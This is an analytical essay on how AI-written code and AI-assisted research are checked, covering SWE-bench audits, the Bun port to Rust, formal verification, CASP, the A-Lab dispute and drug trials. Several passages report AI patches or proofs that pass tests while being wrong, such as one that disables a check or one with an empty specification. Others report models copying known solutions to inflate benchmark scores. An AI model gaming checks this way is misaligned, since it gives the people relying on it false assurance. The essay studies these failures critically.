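Most of the direct evidence on AI-written code comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem consists of a bug report or request and the code as it stood before someone dealt with it. The AI system writes a change to the code, called a patch, without seeing the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two sets of tests that decide the result. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the fix, and are included to catch damage to the rest of the program.

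The developers who made the original fix wrote these tests to check their own patch, and had no reason to think of all the other ways to get the fix wrong.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) made an early attempt to measure the effect in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*. They first ran each project's whole test suite on the passing patches from three AI tools, since the benchmark uses only the test files that the original developers changed. This alone rejected 7.8 per cent of the patches. They then had a language model write tests to expose differences in behaviour between each patch and the developers' own fix, and found a difference for 29.6 per cent of the passing patches.

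Not every difference is an error. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 28.6 per cent of them certainly wrong, from which they estimated that about 11 per cent of all passing patches were wrong. One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, an algebra library. Under a certain setting, the library wrongly rejected an ordinary point as having imaginary coordinates. The AI's patch stopped this by switching off the check for imaginary coordinates under that setting, so the library would also accept points that did have them.

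*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found a higher rate with newer agents and more aggressive tests. The researchers first had a language model write tests for relevant lines of code that existing tests didn't reach. Then they had it write plausible but wrong patches that passed all the tests so far, and add tests to reject those patches. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.78 per cent) of the 11,041 patches from the benchmark's top 30 agents that had previously passed. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent, which moved it from first place to fifth.

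That 19.78 per cent is the share of passing patches that are wrong. The share of wrong patches that pass, *f*, is higher here, at about 36 per cent. Thirty agents each attempted 500 problems, and 3,959 of the 15,000 attempts failed the original tests. Adding the 2,184 wrong patches that passed gives a total of 6,143 wrong patches. This calculation assumes that the new tests are right and that the original ones rejected no good patches.

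Both assumptions are doubtful. Yu and colleagues inspected their new tests and found that those for 53 of the 500 problems required details specific to the developers' own patch. They corrected these before reporting the results, but some of the remaining tests are debatable too. Their main example is a request to change how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The original test used the password "secret". The new test also tries passwords that aren't text, such as whole numbers, and 25 patches fail it because they don't convert the number to text first. The developers' fix does convert it, but the request, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention numerical passwords, so readers may disagree about whether the patches missed a requirement or the test is unfair.

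Yu and colleagues examined 100 rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes that handled the main case but missed others. They suggest that training that rewards passing tests encourages such shallow work. This is plausible, but their classification doesn't show what caused the errors.

### Right patches that fail

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified that looked for the opposite fault. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description for 82 of them (59.4 per cent). This rate doesn't describe the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected problems that were hard for its model, but the 82 flawed problems still make up 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500.

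Some tests were too narrow because they required a particular implementation. In one problem from pylint, a tool that inspects Python code, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`. That name was not in the problem description, so a patch that solved the problem under any other name failed at once. Other tests were too wide because they covered things that the description left out. SymPy's developers had fixed three faults together, but the benchmark's description included only one. Models often fixed that one and failed the tests for the other two.

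A model that has seen the answer can pass even an unfair test. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. In one case, the model's reasoning mentioned a parameter that the problem hadn't, `edit_only`, and roughly which version of Django had introduced it. All the leading models OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts from memory. Their patches may have been right, but a pass under these conditions is weak evidence that the model could fix an unfamiliar bug.

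OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks as doubtful. AI agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark was broken. The agents found that the main fault in 4.1 per cent of tasks was tests that accepted incomplete fixes, while the engineers put the figure at 9.4 per cent.

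The best models had reached 80.3 per cent on the same tasks. If 30 per cent are broken, at least one task in ten was both broken and passed. Weak tests probably explain part of this. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives another reason, which is that some models copied solutions from the projects' stored history of changes. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because of this copying.

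Making tests stricter doesn't solve the problem, since a stricter suite can reject more correct patches as well as more wrong ones. Coding agents already face this trade-off when they write their own tests to decide whether a patch is ready. In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write test suites for 619 problems and ran the suites on 82,579 patches. The suites by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rejected 88.57 per cent of the wrong patches, more than any other agent's, but accepted only 50.20 per cent of the correct ones.

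By the calculation above, these figures mean that if 100 of 1,000 patches are right, filtering with such suites keeps about 50 of them and at most about 103 wrong ones. The share of right patches rises from a tenth to roughly a third, but half of the right patches are lost.

Lu and colleagues also counted how often a suite failed on the original code, passed the developers' fix and judged every other patch correctly. The best agent managed all three on 9.21 per cent of problems. This standard is severe because a problem has more than 130 patches on average, and one misjudged patch disqualifies the suite. Lu and colleagues had also removed the problems that were easy to write tests for.

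"Right" and "wrong" in this experiment mean that a patch passed or failed the official tests. Lu and colleagues tried to exclude problems whose official tests were weak or too specific, but some arbitrary choices remain. In one problem, a web server setting had to accept several network addresses. Only the official tests checked the order of the addresses, and only the agent's suite required an error when the setting was empty. The request mentions neither point, so it would be unfair to blame the agent for the disagreement.

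### What maintainers look for

A patch can behave perfectly and still be one that no project would want. The programmer with the leap-year function could replace it with a list of 400 years, each marked "leap" or "ordinary", and pass a complete test of all 400. The next person to read the code would have to check the list line by line to find out what rule it followed, if any. A test that compares outputs can't measure readability or maintainability (how easily someone can change the code later), because neither affects the output.

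A security hole is usually wrong behaviour on an input that no ordinary user would send. Even if the fraction *e* is only one in a trillion, the program isn't secure, because an attacker will look for that input and send it on purpose.

In an experiment published in March 2026, four active maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for three of the SWE-bench Verified projects. They didn't know who or what had written the patches, of which 265 had passed the automatic tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had previously adopted, and accepted only 68 per cent of them.

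The researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by that 68 per cent, so a model with 34 per cent of its patches accepted would have an adjusted score of 50 per cent. The adjusted scores averaged about 24 percentage points below the automatic test scores, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Their reasons included poor style, but also damage to other code and failure to fix the problem.

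The low acceptance rate for human patches means that the maintainers' verdicts can't serve as ground truth either. The maintainers judged the average human patch about 90 per cent of the way to acceptable, so many of the rejections were probably over details on which maintainers differ. Some rejections of AI patches may be too.

There are other reasons not to read the result as a limit on what AI can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after comments, and better instructions might have fixed much of the poor style. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. However, the researchers asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests in the patches, which made acceptance easier. The maintainers found only one issue out of 27 where the automatic tests had rejected a good patch. That is a much lower share than in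 OpenAI's audit, but 27 is a small sample, and OpenAI had searched among the problems where unfair rejections were most likely.

### Porting a program that already works

Tests are most effective when a working version of the program already exists. When programmers port a program, rewriting it in another language without changing what it does, the old version gives the right answer for any input, so testers can generate as many inputs as they like and compare the two outputs. They can check optimised code the same way, since it must give the same results as the original, and they can measure its speed with a clock.

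Developers don't always use this advantage. Hassnain re-tested the published translations of 11 C-to-Rust systems against the original C and found 160 defects, with defective translations from every system. Of these defects, 93 were plain errors or crashes on ordinary inputs. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 defective translations. In 81 of those cases, the released check had never compared the two programs on an input that would reveal the fault.

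One translated function should compute *n*(2*n* − 1), which is 15 when *n* is 3, but the Rust version computes *n*² and returns 9. A tool that can prove properties of small programs had passed the Rust version, but its settings prevented it from reaching the comparison. It would have missed the fault anyway, because it considered only 0 and 1 as values of *n*, and the two formulas agree on both. Another function should add a given number of characters to a text, but its translation ignores the number and adds them all. The system's developers had replaced the project's tests with 14 of their own, none of which calls this function. The translation fails the project's original test for it.

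Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript outside a web browser, is a more encouraging case. Until 2026, most of its code was in a language called Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner, Bun's creator, used Anthropic's Claude to port 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days, for about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner discloses that Anthropic owns Bun and employs him.

Bun's test suite is written in a third language, TypeScript, and tests the finished program from outside, so it worked on the Rust version unchanged. Willison (2026), who writes about AI and programming, called this a crucial factor. On Linux the suite had 60,624 tests with about 1.39 million comparisons. It covered ordinary functions, memory leaks and extreme loads, such as using up all the network connections a machine allows. Sumner says he skipped or deleted none of the tests and merged the port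 only when all of them passed on every platform.

By July users and developers had found 19 new faults, all since fixed. If the 1.39 million comparisons had been independent random samples of what users do, a fault affecting one use in 100,000 would have had about one chance in a million of going undetected. But nobody draws a test suite at random, and many comparisons check nearly the same thing. One of the new faults lowered the number of file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded that limit. Another came from a safety check that also did work the program needed. Rust leaves checks of that type out of the version that users receive, so that version skipped the work, while the developers' own version ran correctly.

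Kelley (2026), the creator of Zig, objected in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* that the same suite had missed the many bugs Sumner complained about in the Zig version, so passing it was little evidence that a million lines of unreviewed code were correct. Kelley has an obvious interest in the dispute, but the argument is sound, though limited. Sumner lists 128 bugs that the suite missed in the last Zig version and that the new version fixes.

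This doesn't mean the port was reckless. A port only has to be as good as the old program, not free of bugs, and Sumner didn't rely on the test suite alone. Separate instances of Claude reviewed every change with instructions to find faults, and he read much of the code himself. After the merge, his team ran Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files, on 100 billion automatically generated inputs, which led to about 15 more fixes.

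Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run, also helped. Many of the old bugs came from using memory after the program had released it, or from releasing it twice. The compiler rejects ordinary Rust code that could do either, whatever the input, so nobody has to think of a test that would trigger the fault. About 4 per cent of Bun's Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", which allow operations the compiler can't check, so the developers still depend on tests and review for that code.

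## Software: proving code correct

Rust's compiler rules out certain memory errors for every input, without running the program. Formal verification extends this guarantee to any property that somebody can state precisely. The programmer writes a specification, and a tool accepts the program only if there is a proof that the code meets the specification on every permitted input.

### How the proof works

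Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, had a bug that cut off parts of some histograms. The library fitted a box around the chart's points to decide how much to show, but it used a simplified list of points that could leave out the outermost ones. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) turns the bug report into a specification with two main requirements. Every point must lie inside the box, and each side of the box must touch at least one point, which rules out a box that is too large.

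The left side alone is enough to show how a proof goes. Here `xs` holds the horizontal positions of the points:

```
left = xs[0]
for x in xs[1:]:
    if x < left:
        left = x
```

This code's precondition, which the input must satisfy, is that the list isn't empty, because an empty list would crash the first line. Its postcondition, which must hold when the code finishes, is that `left` is one of the positions and no position is smaller. For positions 5, 3 and 7, `left` must be 3.

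The loop may run any number of times, so the proof needs an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. Here the invariant is that `left` is the smallest position examined so far.

- Before the loop, the code has examined only one position, and `left` equals it.
- On each pass, `left` changes if the new position is smaller and stays the same otherwise, so it is still the smallest.
- When the loop ends, the code has examined every position, so the invariant gives the postcondition.

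With a tool such as Dafny, the programmer writes the conditions and the invariant, and an automatic solver tries to fill in these three steps. This saves a lot of work, but the proofs can be fragile. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) describes proofs that stop working after someone renames a variable, with little indication of what to fix. Engineers at Amazon Web Services reported that such failures had delayed releases of their verified authorisation software. Alternatively, a proof assistant such as Lean can express much more elaborate arguments, but somebody has to supply them.

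### What the proof leaves assumed

The corrected matplotlib code turns the simplification off, but it still calls the function that does the simplifying. Verifying that function and everything it calls would be a huge job. Ma and colleagues instead assume, as an axiom, that the function returns exactly the points it received when simplification is off. If the axiom were false, the proof would still be valid, but the chart might be wrong.

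A verified program also depends on software that nobody has verified. AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib. One of its theorems is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. A program that left the data unchanged both times would also satisfy this theorem, so other theorems or tests are needed to show that lean-zip compresses anything. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a test in which an AI agent ran the code 105 million times on automatically generated inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. The agent also crashed lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had verified, with a 156-byte file that gave the size of its contents as several exabytes.

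The checker itself may have faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 that made a bogus proof of the theorem appear to have been checked.

### What verified systems used to cost

The best-known verified system is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls access to the hardware). It has about 8,700 lines of C, and its proofs and supporting material total about 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of C.

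Estimates of the labour that went into seL4 differ, probably because they include different work. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) gives about 22 person-years overall, while *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) gives about 12 person-years of one-off engineering, at an estimated $350 per line. *Context-Free Language Theory Formalization* (2015) gives 11 person-years, and reports that the seL4 team thought a similar project could take 8, about twice as much as one without proofs.

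*A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) reports that testing revealed 16 bugs in seL4's C code and verification revealed another 144. But seL4 is deliberately small, and it leaves complicated jobs such as memory management to programs outside the verified kernel.

At $350 a line, verifying a program the size of Bun's Zig code would cost about $187 million, more than a thousand times the price of the port to Rust. The true figure could be higher, because the effort grows roughly with the square of the specification's size unless engineers can split the specification into parts and verify each separately. Changes to verified code also take substantial work. Donaldson reports that after the seL4 team added one feature, verifying the kernel again took about a person-year.

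CompCert, a verified compiler for C, took six person-years and has about 100,000 lines of proof, according to AbsInt's *The structure of CompCert*. Donaldson gives 42,000 lines, of which 6,000 are the compiler itself, presumably for an earlier version. The main theorem is that the compiled program does only what the source program allows. The theorem gives no useful guarantee for source programs whose behavior the C standard doesn't define, such as one that writes to the third place in a two-place array. The proof also doesn't cover the final steps of assembling and linking the code, which a separate tool can check.

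Within those limits, the guarantee has held up well. Researchers tested CompCert with random programs for about six years of processor time and found no case where it produced wrong code, according to AbsInt's *Formally verified compilation*. They found such errors in every other compiler they tested.

### Proofs written by AI

Language models can propose both invariants and proofs. As in mathematics, a bad suggestion wastes time, but a working checker will reject it. Lean-zip took about 660 sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code over two months, according to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026).

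Agents do well on small programs but less well on larger projects. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that revises its work in response to the errors the verifier reports. It verified 725 of the 782 programs in a standard Dafny benchmark. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 Lean projects with a total of 2,705 specifications, and required them to write both the code and the proofs. The best agent completed 27 projects, and ten were not completed by any agent.

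Ye and colleagues supplied the specifications, and even these contained errors that human reviewers had missed. The benchmark lets an agent submit a proof that no program could satisfy a specification, which exposed some of the errors. Missing requirements are harder to notice. One specification in their bank example requires a newly opened account to have a balance of zero. On its own, it would allow a function that opens the account but also erases everyone else's account.

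When an AI system writes both the code and its specification, a high verification rate may mean very little. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an earlier system that used Dafny to help write Python. Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of its programs on one set of simple tasks, but 94.7 per cent of those had no postcondition, so Dafny had checked, for instance, that they would finish but not that they would give the right answer. Only 1.9 per cent had a postcondition that used a definition from a separate specification.

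Vempaty and colleagues' own system always includes such a link, yet 11 to 15 per cent of its verified Rust programs failed hidden tests. In their example of how this can happen, a program is supposed to return the largest number in a list, but the postcondition requires only that the result not be negative, so a program that always returns 0 passes verification.

### Five hundred real bugs

SWE-Proof, a benchmark by Ma and colleagues, applies verification to ordinary software maintenance. It covers all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. For each problem, AI agents wrote a specification, a verified version of the fix and any axioms it needed. They did this separately in three systems: Nagini, which applies a solver to Python; Velvet, which combines Lean with a solver; and Lean alone. The agents could see the developers' fix and the hidden tests while writing these.

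The agents tested each axiom by running the real function on many inputs. They revised any axiom that an input contradicted or that was too weak to complete the proof. Nagini needed 264 axioms for the 500 problems but Lean needed only 3, because in Lean the agents could usually define the other function outright.

Every specification then had to pass a series of checks, which Ma and colleagues call gates. In the mechanical gates, the verifier had to accept the fix, reject the original buggy code, and reject most versions of the fix with one operator changed. The proof could contain no gaps, and the developers' fix had to pass the official tests.

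In the adversarial gates, language models tried to refute the result by looking for inputs that broke an axiom, wrong programs that the specification would accept, and correct programs that it would reject. They also compared the verified code with the real patch step by step, and an automatic comparison ran the verified code against the repaired Python function on at least 100,000 inputs. Another model tried to work out the fix from the specification, to check whether the specification would give the answer away to agents that later took the test.

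Ma and colleagues acknowledge three gaps that these checks can narrow but no proof can close:

- The specification may not match what people wanted, because they described it in ordinary language.
- An axiom may not match the unchanged code it describes.
- The verified program may not match the Python patch, because each verifier checks code written in its own language.

Without help, Claude Opus 4.8 produced patches that passed the hidden tests for 85.0 per cent of the problems. For each passing patch, a language model tried to write a new test that the patch would fail and the developers' fix would pass. After this audit, the score fell to 58.2 per cent.

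The audit overturned 134 of the 425 passing patches, or 31.5 per cent. Ma and colleagues report this share as 26.8 per cent, but that figure is the difference between the two scores and so is a share of all 500 problems. They also state in an appendix that this audit was never run, while their tables give its result and list one complete run. Until they explain this, the result is best treated as provisional.

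Giving the model a correct specification raised its score on the hidden tests to 95.1 per cent, averaged over the three systems. Telling it only which functions and files to change raised the score to 88.2 per cent, so most of the gain came from something else in the specification. Part of that may have been information missing from the bug report. In one problem from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the fix proposed in the bug report was to cap a threshold at one, but the developers' fix set it to infinity, and so did the hidden test. A correct specification had to mention infinity, which a model could not have worked out from the report, however skilled it was at proof.

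Attempts with a structured English specification did even better on the hidden tests, with 97.8 per cent passing, but an audit cut this to 80.0 per cent. With a formal specification, 94.2 per cent of attempts passed both the tests and verification. This suggests that formality helps, but the comparison is not entirely fair because the two groups were checked differently. The English group's patches were searched directly for errors, whereas the formal group had to prove a separate version of the code correct, and three language models then voted on whether the patch matched it.

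When the model wrote its own specification first, it scored between 83.8 and 85.6 per cent, about the same as without help. When Ma and colleagues asked it for specifications alone, 56 per cent passed an audit by three language models. The most common fault was covering only part of the required change. If a fix involves two functions and the specification describes only one, the proof can be valid even if the other function is wrong.

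Of the specifications written during unsuccessful attempts, 92 per cent failed the audit, compared with 51 per cent of those from successful attempts. The model therefore often produced a patch that passed the tests alongside a specification that missed something.

The results were worse on SWE-bench Pro, where the average change is 146 lines instead of 14. The agents built verified versions of 242 of its 266 Python tasks in all three systems. On those tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.2 per cent without help, which fell to 17.4 per cent after the audit. A correct formal specification lowered the test score slightly, to between 55.8 and 59.9 per cent. Ma and colleagues suggest that it drew the model's attention to the core of the change and away from other necessary edits. An English version of the specification raised the score to 73.1 per cent, which fits that explanation only if the English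 was less distracting.

### Which software can be specified

A compiler has an unusually good specification, because the source program determines what the compiled program should do. Cryptography and communication protocols often have one too. For example, decrypting an encrypted message must return the original, and two computers that follow a protocol must end up agreeing. A kernel offers a fairly small set of services that other programs rely on, so its designers have good reason to keep them stable. Much of this software has many users and changes slowly, which makes the large effort of a proof easier to justify. In March 2026 the CompCert compiler qualified for use with an avionics computer on ATR 42 and 72 aircraft, according to the CompCert website.

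Donaldson is now working on another candidate, the software that runs language models for users. A model's next output is a mathematical function of its internal numbers and the preceding text, so the fast, complicated software that companies use should compute the same function as a simple version.

Specifications for such software still need checking. Donaldson's group wrote a formal model of the control-flow rules in SPIR-V, a language for graphics programs. They compared the model with the official text, the test suites, the standard checking tool and experts' opinions. Each disagreement exposed a mistake in at least one of them, and the official specification now uses the group's simpler rules.

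User interfaces and products with changing requirements are much less suitable for proof. A shop can specify that the total equals the prices minus any discounts, but it can't write a formula for whether customers will find the checkout button. If the shop changes its discount rules every month, somebody also has to revise the specification and the proof. Critics of verification made this objection in 1979. Donaldson thinks AI may weaken it by repairing proofs automatically, but somebody still has to decide what the new rules should be.

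Most programs contain some of each kind of code, and nobody seems to have counted how much there is of each. SWE-bench Pro gives a rough indication. For 22 of the 266 tasks (8 per cent), the agents could not build a useful specification in any system, because the change affected no value that a specification could describe. Sixteen of these tasks only moved or renamed code. Ten of the 22 came from qutebrowser, a desktop web browser, but so did at least 67 of the tasks for which the agents could build a useful specification, so even a program with a large interface has plenty to specify.

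The 8 per cent figure comes from three projects, and the agents had already seen the right answer. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote specifications for the remaining tasks from the request and the existing code, only 31 to 49 per cent passed the audit.

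## Experimental science: measurement as a check

A proof can cover everything a program does because the code and its specification are both written down. Nobody has a complete description of a patient's body, so nobody can prove that a drug lowers blood pressure. Researchers have to measure the effect, which gives statistical evidence for one claim under certain assumptions.

### What a measurement shows

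Suppose 100 patients take a new drug and another 100 take a dummy pill. In the drug group 65 recover, compared with 50 in the other group. If the drug did nothing, chance would still produce a gap of 15 percentage points or more, in either direction, about 3 times in 100. The data are consistent with a true benefit of about 2 to 28 points.

These figures are valid only if researchers divided the patients at random, the doctors who judged recovery didn't know who had taken what, and nobody ended the trial early because the results looked good. They also apply only to similar patients, at that dose and under that definition of recovery.

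Repeating an experiment can add a lot of evidence, whereas rerunning a test suite on an unchanged program usually adds none. Suppose one drug in ten works, and a trial gives positive results for 80 per cent of the drugs that work and 2.5 per cent of those that don't. Then 78 per cent of the drugs that test positive work. Among drugs that also test positive in a second trial of the same quality, the figure is 99 per cent, provided the second trial doesn't share the faults of the first.

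### The steps of a project

The experiment is only one part of a research project. The costs and times below are rough and vary widely between fields.

| Step | Check | Cost | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Experts' opinion, then whether anyone uses the answer | Hours of expert time | Weeks for an opinion, often decades for use |
| Hypothesis | Comparison with existing data, then an experiment | Little at first, then the price of the experiment | Hours, then months or years |
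| Design | Sample-size calculation and outside review | Days of expert time | Weeks |
| Execution | Calibration, control samples, repetition | Small, except that repetition can double the bill | Minutes for calibration, as long as the original for repetition |
| Analysis | Rerunning the code, or a fresh analysis of the raw data | Hours to weeks of work | Hours to weeks |
| Interpretation | Reviewers, rival explanations, further experiments | Hours of reviewing, or another project | Months to years |

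The easiest checks are on execution and analysis, but they cover only part of each step. Rerunning the code checks whether the data give the reported number, but not whether the researchers chose a sensible statistical method.

An experiment's design is harder to check than it looks. To decide how many patients a trial needs, its designers guess how large the effect will be and calculate how many patients would probably be enough to detect it. A reviewer can check the calculation in an hour but has no such check for the guess. *The role of research ethics committees in addressing optimism* examined 50 clinical trials, of which 25 had a statistically significant result. Designers usually aim for at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect they expect, so many of these trials' designers probably overestimated the effect, though some of the treatments may not have worked at all. The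 study excluded another 31 trials because no report of their main result was available.

Reviewers often disagree about the finished work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two separate committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated.

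### Protein structure: a blind test

Protein structure prediction had a much better check. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and working out the shape by experiment can take months or years. Since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested predictions against shapes that laboratories have determined but not yet published. Entrants predict each shape from the protein's amino acid sequence alone.

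To calculate the main score, a computer lays the predicted structure over the measured one and finds the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The score is the average of these four percentages. For example, if 60 per cent of the amino acids are within 1 ångström, 80 per cent within 2, 90 per cent within 4 and 98 per cent within 8, the score is 82. The 
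calculation can be done in seconds.

In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of about 92, close to the level at which differences between the predicted and measured structures may come from errors in the measurement as much as in the prediction. Biologists had good reason to trust the result, because the contest's answers were unpublished and nobody could adjust a prediction to fit them.

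The score is easy to compute, but it depends on years of laboratory work by other people. AlphaFold learned from roughly 170,000 structures that experimenters had determined over half a century, and each contest needs new ones. The measured shape also usually comes from a crystal or a frozen sample, whereas many proteins move and change shape in a living cell. A good score therefore doesn't show how the protein behaves there, let alone whether a drug that binds to it would help a patient.

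### The A-Lab dispute

The A-Lab at Berkeley also had a fast automatic check, but no independent answer to compare its results with. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how robots mix and heat powders, then measure the product with X-rays. Crystals scatter the X-rays into a pattern of peaks, which machine-learning models use to suggest which compounds are present. Another program tests the suggestion by fitting calculated patterns to the measured one. If the target makes up half of the product or less, the system tries another recipe.

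The original paper claimed 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) re-analysed the published patterns and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. It found errors in the analysis of 35 of the 36 compounds the lab had classed as full successes. In 18 cases the calculated pattern fitted too badly to support the claim.

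The most common error, in 24 cases, concerned how the atoms were arranged. One target contained lead, tin, antimony and oxygen. In the predicted compound, tin and antimony each have their own positions in the crystal, while in a compound already known they share the same positions at random. X-rays scatter off electrons, and tin has 50 and antimony 51, so the two compounds produce almost identical X-ray patterns and the measurement could not distinguish them.

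In another case, the measurement could have settled whether the lab had made an ordered compound of magnesium, nickel and oxygen. Such a compound should produce an extra peak at about 21 degrees, and the lab's pattern had none. Leeman and colleagues argue that a researcher who claims a new material must also test whether known materials explain the data. A good fit isn't enough, because different structures can give the same pattern.

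Chemistry World reports that Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the lab, defended the results in December 2023. He agreed that a person could do a better analysis, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

The team later changed its claims. In their *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that they used "new" to mean new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They re-analysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes; the other four were inconclusive. They also dropped one further compound because it had been in the training data. Reviewers assessed this re-analysis after publication. The corrected paper gives the result as 36 of 57 targets. These are not the same 36 that Leeman and colleagues examined.

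Much of the disagreement is about the specification. The corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of the target as a success, so a compound can pass even if chemists have known about it for decades. The lab worked fairly well by that standard, but apparently failed if the goal was to discover new materials. The quality of the fits is harder for outsiders to judge. Leeman and colleagues had to recover the data from published graphs, which they acknowledge lowered its quality, while the lab's team had the original data but was checking its own work.

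### Drug trials

The decisive check on a new drug is a trial in people. Phase I trials mainly test safety and how the body handles the drug, Phase II trials look for signs that it works, and Phase III trials test it on larger groups.

IQVIA (2026), a company that runs trials for drug makers, puts the median time for clinical development at 10 years in 2025. *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), written by an IQVIA executive for Applied Clinical Trials, gives 9.7 years for 2023 and 8.9 for 2024. Enrolling patients took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before. Some of the ten years is spent waiting between trials, and the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that these gaps grew by three months. Better management could shorten the gaps, but not the time a disease takes to respond to treatment.

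Estimates of the cost of developing a new drug differ by a factor of nearly four. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues, 2025) gives a median of $708 million and a mean of $1.31 billion for drugs approved in 2019, including the cost of failed drugs and of capital. A few very expensive drugs raise the mean. Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom* gives an average of $2.67 billion in 2025, but it covers only the 20 largest companies.

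About 6.7 per cent of the drugs that enter Phase I now reach approval, down from 10.4 per cent in 2014, according to pharmaphorum's *Clinical development rates are falling*. The rate varies with the disease. Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* gives 19.1 per cent for blood disorders, 4.7 per cent for cancer and 4.5 per cent for respiratory disease. Companies are testing more cancer drugs than before, which may explain part of the fall.

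AI seems to help most with the properties that are easiest to measure in advance. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* cites an analysis in which molecules discovered with AI passed Phase I at a rate of 80 to 90 per cent, well above average, but passed Phase II at an ordinary rate of about 40 per cent. A computer can learn from past measurements which molecules the body tolerates, but nobody has a large dataset showing which proteins can be blocked to relieve a disease. The analysis covered only around sixty molecules, and AI companies may have chosen easier targets. IQVIA reports a 75 per cent Phase I success rate for AI-enabled programmes at smaller drug companies, but this too is little evidence that the drugs work.

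### AI agents and unpublished questions

The step-by-step view helps explain why AI systems can do much of the work in a research project and still produce a poor paper. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two AI papers that were submitted to NeurIPS but not yet public. One question was about the structure of the "personas" that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when tabular data no longer resemble a model's training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model and further credit for experiments. The papers' human authors then graded the results as if they were conference submissions.

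The agents did all the engineering, except that the researchers had to fix one fault in the software around the model. The agents reviewed literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. In one run, a repeat experiment seemed to reverse the main finding, and the agent rechecked its statistics and found an error.

The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with hypotheses similar to the authors' own, but they abandoned the ambitious ones after weak experiments on small or artificial datasets. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

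The agents also had AI reviewers, which noticed many of the same faults as the human authors. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. But it listed serious faults alongside many trivial ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable reviewer could be used to train better research agents. They can't tell whether theirs was reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have had the same record.

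Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and had their own ideas about how to answer the questions. But the papers also had plain faults, such as exceeding the page limit, and a further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. The study is a poor guide to how long the weakness will last, because newer models have come out since, some of which Kirgis and colleagues plan to test. It does show that success at engineering didn't carry over to judging evidence in these runs.

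### A disputed enzyme

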